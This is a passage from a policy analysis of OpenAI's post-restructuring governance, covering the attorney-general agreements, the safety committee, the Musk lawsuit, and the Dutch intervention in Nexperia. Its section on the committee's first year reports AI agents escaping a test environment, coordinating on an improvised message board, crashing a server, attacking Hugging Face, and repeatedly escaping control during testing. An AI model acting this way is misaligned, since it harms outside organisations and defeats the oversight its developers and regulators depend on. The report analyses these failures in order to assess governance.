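- issues more Class N shares;
- creates new shares that can vote for directors, with exceptions for some shares such as those it issues in acquisitions;
- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

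Dismissing the chief executive is not on this list. OpenAI Group's board can do that without asking the Foundation.

The memorandum also records the charter's rule that directors consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions. The scope of that rule could matter a great deal in a leadership dispute. Suppose directors want to dismiss a chief executive for giving them false information about safety checks. If this counts as a safety decision, they must disregard the billions of dollars that investors might lose. If it counts as an ordinary loss of trust, which is how the lawyers who reviewed Altman's dismissal described that case, they must also weigh shareholders' interests. The memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

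The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees the safety of model development and release. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation and OpenAI Group had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over safety decisions and send Bonta a copy. The Foundation must tell him in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

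Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI Group must also have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who counts as independent.

Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff every quarter, or more often "as needed". OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The public depends mostly on this report, while Bonta's office can also examine what OpenAI tells it privately.

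Under its memorandum with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, the OpenAI Foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or otherwise materially weakens its special shares, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to examine most of these changes and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. The notice gives him time to object, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

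The clause about moving headquarters has little to do with the mission. The memorandum's opening paragraphs mention jobs, economic growth and tax revenue, and Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among his main achievements. The clause is a mild example of how an official who protects a company's governance can also pursue his state's interests. OpenAI need not keep the promise if doing so would conflict with the mission or the directors' duties.

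Any dispute about the memorandum goes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. A California court can therefore hear a claim that OpenAI broke its promises, which in practice settles much of what OpenAI's lawyers had left open in May. Directors' duties still come from Delaware law, which the memorandum refers to several times. Only Bonta and the Foundation acting together can end the agreement. Bonta's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having told him the truth and left out nothing material, and he kept all his other legal rights.

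### How the Delaware statement differs

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, whose commitments on appointments, the mission, the SSC and nonprofit-only directors closely match California's. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that criticised the restructuring, compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for nearly every California commitment. The main exceptions were the promises about keeping headquarters and charitable assets in California.

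In Not For Private Gain's comparison, the Delaware notice duty covers only a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission and a weakening of the special shares. California's list has the same three items plus the headquarters. The Delaware Department of Justice described the duty more broadly when it announced that Jennings would receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which sounds broad enough to include a dismissal.

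The two attorneys general therefore have much the same information rights but slightly different positions. Bonta has a contract and a named court. Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries under the law that governs the directors' duties, so she is better placed to argue that a director has betrayed the mission.

### Would the agreements help in a leadership dispute?

OpenAI's duty to notify an attorney general depends on a change to its structure, so neither agreement requires it to give notice when it dismisses a chief executive or a director. The table shows how this would work in several kinds of dispute.

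| Event | Advance notice | What an attorney general could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board dismisses the chief executive | None | Ask for a meeting and information |
| The Foundation replaces OpenAI Group's directors | None | Defend the Foundation's right to appoint directors if the company resists |
| The Foundation's directors remove one another | None | Sue if the removal breaches their duty to the mission |
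| The Foundation replaces members of the SSC | None, unless the committee's authority changes | Check that the chair still serves only on the Foundation's board |
| OpenAI Group ignores the SSC's order to halt a release | None | Go to court to defend the committee's authority |
| A settlement gives investors control, or sells the company | 21 days | Examine the deal and sue to stop it |

If the events of November 2023 happened again, OpenAI would not have to notify either state at any stage. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, give in to staff and investors, and appoint their own successors, which would change only who runs the company and who sits on its board.

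The 21-day rule would apply if investors demanded control in exchange for ending the dispute, or if the directors tried to merge OpenAI with a competitor, as they discussed with Anthropic in 2023. The Foundation would have to wait three weeks after giving notice before agreeing to either. Bonta's office would treat a notice that arrived on a Saturday as filed on Monday, and would not treat an incomplete notice as filed. The delay could help directors under pressure, because they could truthfully say they were not allowed to give up the charity's control that week, and the panic might pass in the meantime.

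The memorandum would also help informally. It confirms that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, so a director told that she would breach her duties unless she resigned, as Helen Toner was in 2023, could point to this clause. Bonta's staff have also met OpenAI's leaders and read its governing documents, so they could quickly send the kind of protective letter that neither state was ready to write in 2023.

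A dispute among the Foundation's directors would be harder to deal with. Bonta's agreement is with the Foundation, and if two factions each claimed to be its rightful board, he would first have to decide whom to talk to. The Foundation's lawyers might not settle this either. OpenAI's deputy general counsel, who works for the operating company, signed the memorandum on the Foundation's behalf, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation has its own lawyers.

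Under the agreements, OpenAI remains largely independent in choosing its leaders. No official can appoint a director, approve a chief executive or reverse a dismissal. Officials can therefore protect the charity's control over the company, but not the directors who use it. If staff and investors forced the Foundation to replace its whole board with people they preferred, the charity would still have every right in the memorandum.

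### The Safety and Security Committee's first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models were involved or how long they were delayed. Still, his testimony is sworn evidence that the committee has affected releases.

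The harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had several warnings. In May, staff noticed that agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. The attack followed that month, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

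OpenAI was still testing the models, so the committee's power to halt a release did not apply. But the committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, and it could have demanded safer tests if it had known about the warnings. OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew. The chair receives the same safety information as OpenAI Group's board, so he may never hear of an incident that managers do not report to that board. The directors had a similar problem in 2023, when they depended on the chief executive for the information they needed to supervise him.

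OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI also commissioned an independent report. These steps are reasonable, but they came after the attack, and the committee is meant to catch such problems beforehand.

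In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published an assessment of 20 commitments OpenAI had made to the two states. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more because it had seen no sign of a breach. It listed three as potentially breached: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It found one only partly met, one unclear and two not yet due. The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can check, because the contract that gives the SSC its approval right and the agreement on resources are both secret.

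The campaign's most practical criticism was about staff. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants but had not appointed a chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Not For Private Gain campaigns for stricter oversight and relies on public evidence, so it may have missed staff whom OpenAI has not announced. OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by publishing how many people at the Foundation oversee the company full-time.

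The assessment also noted that nine of the Foundation's ten directors sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 the Foundation had added two directors, the heads of the digital bank Nubank and the financial company BNY, and placed both on OpenAI Group's board too. OpenAI had said publicly that it wanted overlapping boards to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because two boards with different members could disagree about who should run the company and start a leadership dispute.

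On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a second nonprofit-only director. Christiano led OpenAI's work on aligning AI systems with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, then founded a research nonprofit and advised the US government on testing AI models. He also became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board and joined the SSC, where his expertise makes it harder for company staff to mislead the committee. He kept his government job but promised to stay out of the government's work on OpenAI and on evaluating models. He said publicly that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

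His appointment did not change who holds the majority. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, still sit on both boards, so most of the votes to remove OpenAI Group's directors would have to come from those same directors. The removal power works best against an outside threat, such as investors who want their own candidates on the company's board. It is much less useful in a dispute over the company's leadership, unless several dual directors turn against a colleague. Five votes on OpenAI Group's nine-member board would be enough to dismiss Altman, but the two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board have no vote there.

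The first annual report on the mission was due around the end of October 2026, if the year ran from the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had found no report in early September, and none appears to have been published by mid-November. The campaign had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had delayed models, what staff it had, and whether managers had told it about the incidents that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

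### California takes OpenAI to court

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena for information at the end of that month. He said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable". On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in the San Francisco Superior Court.

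The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on charity law or breach of the memorandum. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without enough monitoring. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants court orders against unsafe practices, the return of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims.

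OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. His point about the industry has some merit, since Anthropic's models had also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's case was more serious because its agents worked together on a large scale and had shown warning signs for weeks.

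Bonta's choice of law makes sense because, to win under the memorandum's mission-only rule, he would have to show what directors considered when they made particular decisions. Under the laws he chose, he can rely on what OpenAI did and told the public. But the state has alleged a serious safety failure at OpenAI without basing its case on the agreement it negotiated to prevent one, which suggests that the memorandum is a weak tool for policing safety, even in the area where it gives the Foundation the most power.

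The investigation also raises doubts about the regular meetings. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. If the state's account is right, quarterly meetings with senior managers did not get it the information it wanted about safety incidents, and it would be unwise to expect better access during a leadership dispute.

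The suit has also changed Bonta's position in any future leadership dispute, because he supervises the charity and is now suing it. The remedies reported so far would not change OpenAI's leaders, but he has publicly blamed the company's culture for putting growth ahead of safety. If he urged the directors to follow proper procedure after a dismissal, supporters of the dismissed chief executive could reasonably question his neutrality. Jennings would be more credible because she does not appear to have taken similar action against OpenAI.

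### Were the concessions too weak?

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the agreements came out. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. This overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, but that attempt failed, so it supports his broader doubt about whether the formal power works. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is better evidence against his claim.

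Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", partly because it ended the cap on investors' profits. It says the remaining safeguards are weaker than those in OpenAI's original structure but still worth defending. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' review on the agreements' first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It objected to the overlapping boards and the directors' financial interests. Altman held more than $2 billion in stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, and he, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract.

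Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, views the settlement more favourably. She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that it protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI says that the attorneys general "helped strengthen the governance framework" and that Christiano's appointment built on it.

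Aprill's comparison with the earlier proposals is the right way to judge what the officials achieved. Without the officials, the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the company, and there would be little for anyone to defend in a future dispute. But the critics are right about how the structure works from day to day. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety rules, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The SSC has to step in to stop him. A serious disagreement between them could easily turn into a leadership dispute, in which the committee would need the support of directors who also answer for the company's commercial success.

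The attorneys general could have asked for a Foundation board with a majority of nonprofit-only directors, for staff who work only for the SSC, and for immediate notice of any dismissal. A nonprofit-only majority would have made it easier to discipline the company's leaders, but OpenAI might have refused it as likely to cause conflict between the boards. The other two requests would have burdened OpenAI little. Notice within a day of a dismissal would not have let officials block it, but it would have told them of the dispute before staff and investors had settled it.

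The first real use of the agreements' 21-day rule may come when OpenAI sells shares to the public. OpenAI filed paperwork for a listing in June 2026 and now expects to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. New investors may want meaningful voting power, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the SSC's contract will survive the sale. If the terms materially weaken those shares, both attorneys general will have 21 days to decide whether to go to court.

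## Musk v. OpenAI: asking a court to remove the leaders

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million in its early years. In early 2018 he proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board. He started a competing developer, xAI, in 2023, and a year later he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. The attorneys general changed OpenAI's structure but left its leaders in place, whereas Musk wanted a federal judge to remove them.

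### Why a donor might be able to sue

A donor to a charity normally gives up the money and any say over it, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California makes some exceptions for charitable trusts, in which property must be held and used only for a charitable purpose. Section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code lets several parties sue over a breach of such a trust, including the charity's own directors and officers, the attorney general, anyone the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets.

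Musk had left the board, and Bonta's office refused to let him sue in the state's name. He therefore had to show that his gifts came with conditions that gave him a lasting interest in how OpenAI used them. He had no signed gift agreement. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on emails with Altman and Brockman to show that he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. This was unusual, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, because donors normally rely on an agreement with the charity rather than one among its founders.

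Musk's lawyers cited a 2005 California case in which a donor sued a University of California foundation over an endowment. Endowments usually come with written terms, so that case is a weak guide to gifts based on emails. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said the gifts came with no conditions.

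### From the first filing to the 2025 ruling

Musk first sued in February 2024, in a California state court, and filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August. In November he expanded the case to 26 claims and added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who works for his companies, as plaintiffs. He then asked Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction to temporarily block OpenAI's first restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. He argued, among other things, that neither attorney general had approved the plan.

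The judge refused on 4 March 2025 to stop the transaction before trial. A plaintiff needs strong evidence to get such an order, and she called Musk's chances on the charitable trust claim a "toss-up". But she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments to him, according to Courthouse News. She also found that neither Musk nor Zilis could sue over alleged self-dealing by directors, because neither was still on the board.

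The judge refused the injunction but offered a faster trial on the central claims, which Musk accepted. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, said in Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) that the decision was still a win for Musk because she saw possible merit in his claim. *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further and argued that she would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing. She wrote that fairness would favour the plaintiffs if a trust existed and OpenAI had breached it, but those were two of the main points in dispute, so she was less committed than the essay suggests.

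Two months later OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Neither OpenAI nor Jennings's office credited Musk, but the prospect of an early trial probably made the original plan less attractive to a company whose investors wanted certainty.

On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's derivative claims, which he had brought on behalf of the nonprofit, so he could now sue only for wrongs to himself. In January 2026 she denied OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial.

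### What Musk asked for

In January 2026, Musk sought money for himself. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the 50% to 75% of that value he credited to Musk's contributions. Including Microsoft's alleged gains, the claim came to between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to International Business Times. The lawsuit was about protecting a charity, but the award would have given a large part of the charity's wealth to Musk, one of the world's richest people. Wazzan agreed in his deposition that part of the nonprofit's economic interest would pass to Musk.

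Three weeks before the trial, Musk gave up any payment to himself. In Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, he asked for orders that would:

- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company;
- make the two men hand over to the charity the shares and other benefits they had gained from the for-profit business;
- return all other improper gains to the charity, including Microsoft's;
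- unwind the for-profit conversion and the restructuring;
- hold OpenAI permanently to its founding commitments, with the court overseeing any product release, fundraising or transaction that affected them.

The filing gave no total. Hadas Gold and Samantha Delouya of CNN put the sum for the nonprofit at more than $130 billion, while other news reports put it at $150 billion.

OpenAI (2026) objected that Musk was trying to recover money for the nonprofit, although the judge had already ruled that he could not sue on its behalf. The objection was fair, and it left Musk in an awkward position. If he asked for money for himself, he appeared to be profiting at a charity's expense, but the court had denied him the right to sue for the charity.

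OpenAI had an even stronger case against removing Altman. Under section 5223 of the Corporations Code, only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director. California's attorney general had brought both of the cases Musk cited in which charities lost their directors. Musk relied instead on the courts' broad powers to correct a breach of charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers had set aside a second phase of the trial for remedies, but because of the outcome of the first phase, she never had to decide whether Musk's argument was right.

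The permanent court oversight Musk requested would have affected OpenAI's independence more than the removals. OpenAI's board would have chosen Altman's successor, but a federal judge could have reviewed product releases and fundraising for as long as the order lasted. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware do not give state officials comparable power.

### Where the attorneys general stood

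Neither attorney general supported Musk's suit. Bonta refused to, and Jennings, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, filed a brief at the injunction stage as a friend of the court, a non-party that offers information or argument. Both then negotiated their own terms with OpenAI and did not object to the 2025 restructuring.

They did not rule on Musk's accusations either. Under its terms, Bonta's agreement with OpenAI has "no impact on any other case". *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let OpenAI's witnesses mention their negotiations with the two officials but barred them from telling the jury what the officials had decided. Gonzalez Rogers imposed this limit at Musk's request, because nobody from either office was due to testify and he could not have cross-examined anyone about the decisions.

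The officials were judging a new structure, while Musk complained mainly about what OpenAI had done since 2019. Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, said in a deposition that he was concerned with "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 transaction. This weakened Musk's case for what he called his most fundamental request, unwinding that transaction.

### The verdict

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. By then, two claims against OpenAI remained. One was breach of charitable trust, and the other was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Microsoft faced a related claim of helping OpenAI breach the trust. The judge had to decide these claims herself, so the nine jurors only advised her.

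Much of the testimony was about Altman's honesty and his 2023 dismissal. OpenAI's expert witnesses included the law professors John Coates (Harvard) and Daniel Hemel (New York University), who saw nothing wrong with the for-profit business. Coates said it had generated around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That figure is evidence against the complaint that the charity lost money, but it doesn't address Musk's complaint that the charity lost its purpose.

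The outcome depended on whether Musk sued in time. He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. He filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024, so he could not rely on harm that he knew about, or should have known about, before August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for the enrichment claim. A third cut-off, November 2021, is three years before his expanded complaint. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists all three dates.

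OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known of plans for a for-profit business since 2017 and had pushed for one himself. He stopped his quarterly $5 million donations in 2017, and in September 2020 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk testified that Altman had kept reassuring him, and that he concluded the charity had been "stolen" only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He had an argument, since a donor can doubt a charity's direction without knowing of a breach, but the 2020 tweet was hard to reconcile with his account.

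On 18 May 2026 the jurors unanimously found that Musk had filed both claims too late. Gold and Delouya's *Musk loses case against OpenAI* reported that they deliberated for about 90 minutes, while Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported just under two hours. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and adopted it in a written order two days later.

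The jurors found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and the verdict form required them to stop there, so nobody ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable duty or whether Microsoft had helped them. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, the argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff for a rival business should count against him.

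The jurors answered questions only about time limits, but both sides claimed more than that. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity.

The deadlines for private claims do not apply to California's attorney general, who has ten years to sue over a charity's assets. In principle, the state has until 2029 to challenge steps OpenAI took in 2019, though Attorney General Bonta has shown no interest in doing so.

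### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case before appealing, and other parts of his lawsuit were unresolved. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which federal rules allow when there is no good reason for delay.

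Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal analysis covering events up to 10 August, reported that Gonzalez Rogers had not decided this request and that Musk had not appealed. He appears not to have done so since. (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported an appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July, but in a separate suit.) Gonzalez Rogers has suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury decided a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

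The remaining claims are mostly about competition, including an allegation that OpenAI discouraged its investors from backing rivals. OpenAI has its own claims against Musk and xAI for unfair competition. In July the judge appointed a mediator, and the talks are confidential. A settlement could also end Musk's effort to revive the charity claims, so two competitors could close a case about a charity's duty to the public without the public learning why.

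### A useful enforcer or a rival with a weapon?

One argument for letting donors sue is that few other people can protect a charity. Musk's lawyers cited a law review article by Morgan Wahler on the weaknesses of leaving this to attorneys general, and OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. Neither Delaware nor California is known to have challenged the creation of the for-profit business in 2019. Musk first sued eight months before Jennings opened her review, and about two months before Bonta's investigation began, judging by Bonta's account of its length. Both officials may have been preparing to act before Musk sued.

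The trial also produced a public record that no official had produced, including much of the sworn evidence on the 2023 dismissal and the Safety and Security Committee's work. Whatever Musk's motives were, his lawsuit gave people much more information for judging how OpenAI is governed.

Musk's motives were still a serious problem. A competitor can gain from a lawsuit it loses, because the other company spends money, its executives spend weeks preparing to testify, and investors worry about the result. Musk's requests would have removed the two top leaders of OpenAI, a rival of xAI, and put OpenAI's fundraising under a judge's supervision just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Gonzalez Rogers found his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" and said his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue".

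In February 2025, while the judge was considering the injunction, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected the bid. Its lawyers asked the judge to consider the offer as evidence that Musk wanted the technology for himself, but she had no need to after refusing the injunction, according to Local News Matters. The bid was hard to reconcile with his argument in court that OpenAI had to remain a charity devoted to its founding purpose. But buying a charity's assets at a fair price is legal, and the offer gave officials a figure to compare with whatever OpenAI proposed to pay the nonprofit for giving up control.

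The bid may have strengthened the arrangements it threatened. Within days, OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board to defend against a hostile takeover (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*). The nonprofit's control now rests on such rights.

OpenAI also sought help from officials. On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, it asked both attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk seeks removal of OpenAI's Altman, Brockman in lawsuit* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, alleged that Musk had coordinated attacks on the company with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Trial evidence later included messages in which the two men discussed possibly buying OpenAI together. Rivals' plans for a joint bid may be a fair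 subject for a competition inquiry. But OpenAI was asking the officials who supervise the charity to investigate the main person suing it, and neither is known to have done so.

California can already consider a claim separately from the person who wants to bring it. The attorney general can let a private person run and pay for a suit in the state's name, and can refuse a competitor, as Bonta did with Musk. But this process depends on the same official whose inaction donors may be complaining about. Written gift terms protect donors better, because a donor can enforce a clear contractual condition without an official's permission.

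Removing leaders is different from enforcing the terms of a gift. Musk wanted Altman removed even if OpenAI's directors reviewed the evidence properly and decided to keep him. Without a finding of serious wrongdoing, a court order removing him would have been an overriding intervention. Section 5223 sensibly leaves such requests to insiders and the attorney general, who also have their own motives but do not run a competing AI company.

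## Nexperia in 2025: a government and a court take over a chipmaker's governance

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars, phones and household electronics, and does not develop AI. Its case is relevant because a government and a court formally intervened in its leadership dispute in autumn 2025, and both gave poor governance as the reason.

Nexperia grew out of the Dutch electronics group Philips and is based in Nijmegen. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company listed in Shanghai, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. Zhang owned 15% of Wingtech and the Chinese government indirectly held another 30%, according to *Nexperia* by the Dutch lawyer Onno Hennis (2025).

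### The quarrel between Zhang and his managers

Western governments had distrusted Nexperia's Chinese ownership for years, and Britain had blocked the company's purchase of a chip plant in Wales. In late 2023 Nexperia asked the Dutch economic affairs ministry to help it gain recognition as a Dutch business. The company promised the state a supervisory board with real decision-making powers but never kept the promise.

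American export restrictions made the issue urgent. The United States had put Wingtech on its entity list, a trade blacklist, in December 2024. In early 2025 Nexperia was preparing to change its corporate structure to avoid being listed too, according to court documents reported by Baptista and Sterling. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Zhang resisted measures that would have helped the company qualify as Dutch. At the end of September, the United States extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

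By then Zhang was also in conflict with his European managers. The court later found indications that he had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, restricted the European managers' powers and announced their dismissal. It also took the provisional view that he had a conflict of interest when he told Nexperia to place orders worth €200 million with a Chinese company he controlled. Nexperia did not need the products and could not use them, and the judges thought he was trying to cover the other company's losses.

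Zhang denies the allegations. At a hearing in January 2026, lawyers for him and Wingtech described him as a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through geopolitical trouble, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. No court has yet made a final finding of mismanagement.

### The minister's order

On 30 September 2025, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. This 1952 Cold War law lets ministers control the use, modification and maintenance of goods to prepare for or respond to extraordinary circumstances, according to Wikiwand's *Goods Availability Act*. Hennis writes that no economic affairs minister had issued an order under it before.

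The legal test was loose, requiring Karremans only to judge that Nexperia's products might become unavailable in an emergency. He did not have to prove misconduct, and nobody had to request the order or approve it in advance. He said he had acted on serious signs that Zhang was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. He later added that there had been plans to close or sharply reduce the European sites once enough had been moved.

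The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European business or the supply of chips. The order could last for up to a year, and ordinary production could continue. Anyone affected could object and go to court, but only after the order had taken effect. Karremans kept the order secret until others revealed it on 12 October. No court is known to have ruled on it.

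Karremans justified his order by citing "serious governance shortcomings", but his aim was to keep production in Europe. If Nexperia's directors had declared every conflict of interest, consulted their colleagues and then voted to move the factories to China, the company's governance would have worked, but the minister would still have had a reason to stop them. His order gave the state a veto over what Nexperia's leaders could do, rather than protecting the rules for choosing them.

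American pressure also makes his motives harder to judge. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* reported that US officials had warned the Dutch that Nexperia would be blacklisted unless its Chinese owners were removed. In his letter to parliament of 14 October, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), Karremans wrote that no other country had instructed him to issue the order and that he had consulted none. That may be true, but he acted one day after it became clear that the American restrictions would cover Nexperia, so he may still have been responding to the threat.

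### The Enterprise Chamber's measures

The Enterprise Chamber is a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how Dutch companies are run. It can order an investigation if there are valid reasons to doubt a company's policy or the conduct of its affairs. It can also impose temporary measures, without first finding mismanagement, if the company, its business or the investigation needs them.

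On 1 October, the day after the minister's order, several of Zhang's fellow directors petitioned the court on Nexperia's behalf. They asked it to suspend him, appoint an independent director and put Wingtech's shares in the hands of a custodian. The judges granted the request within hours, without hearing Zhang or Wingtech. Hennis says that the Chamber had never done this before. After an emergency hearing, it gave a reasoned provisional ruling on 7 October and kept three measures in place:

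- Zhang could no longer act as a director.
- A temporary non-executive director received a casting vote on the board.
- A court-appointed custodian took over all but one of the shares, and with them the right to vote.

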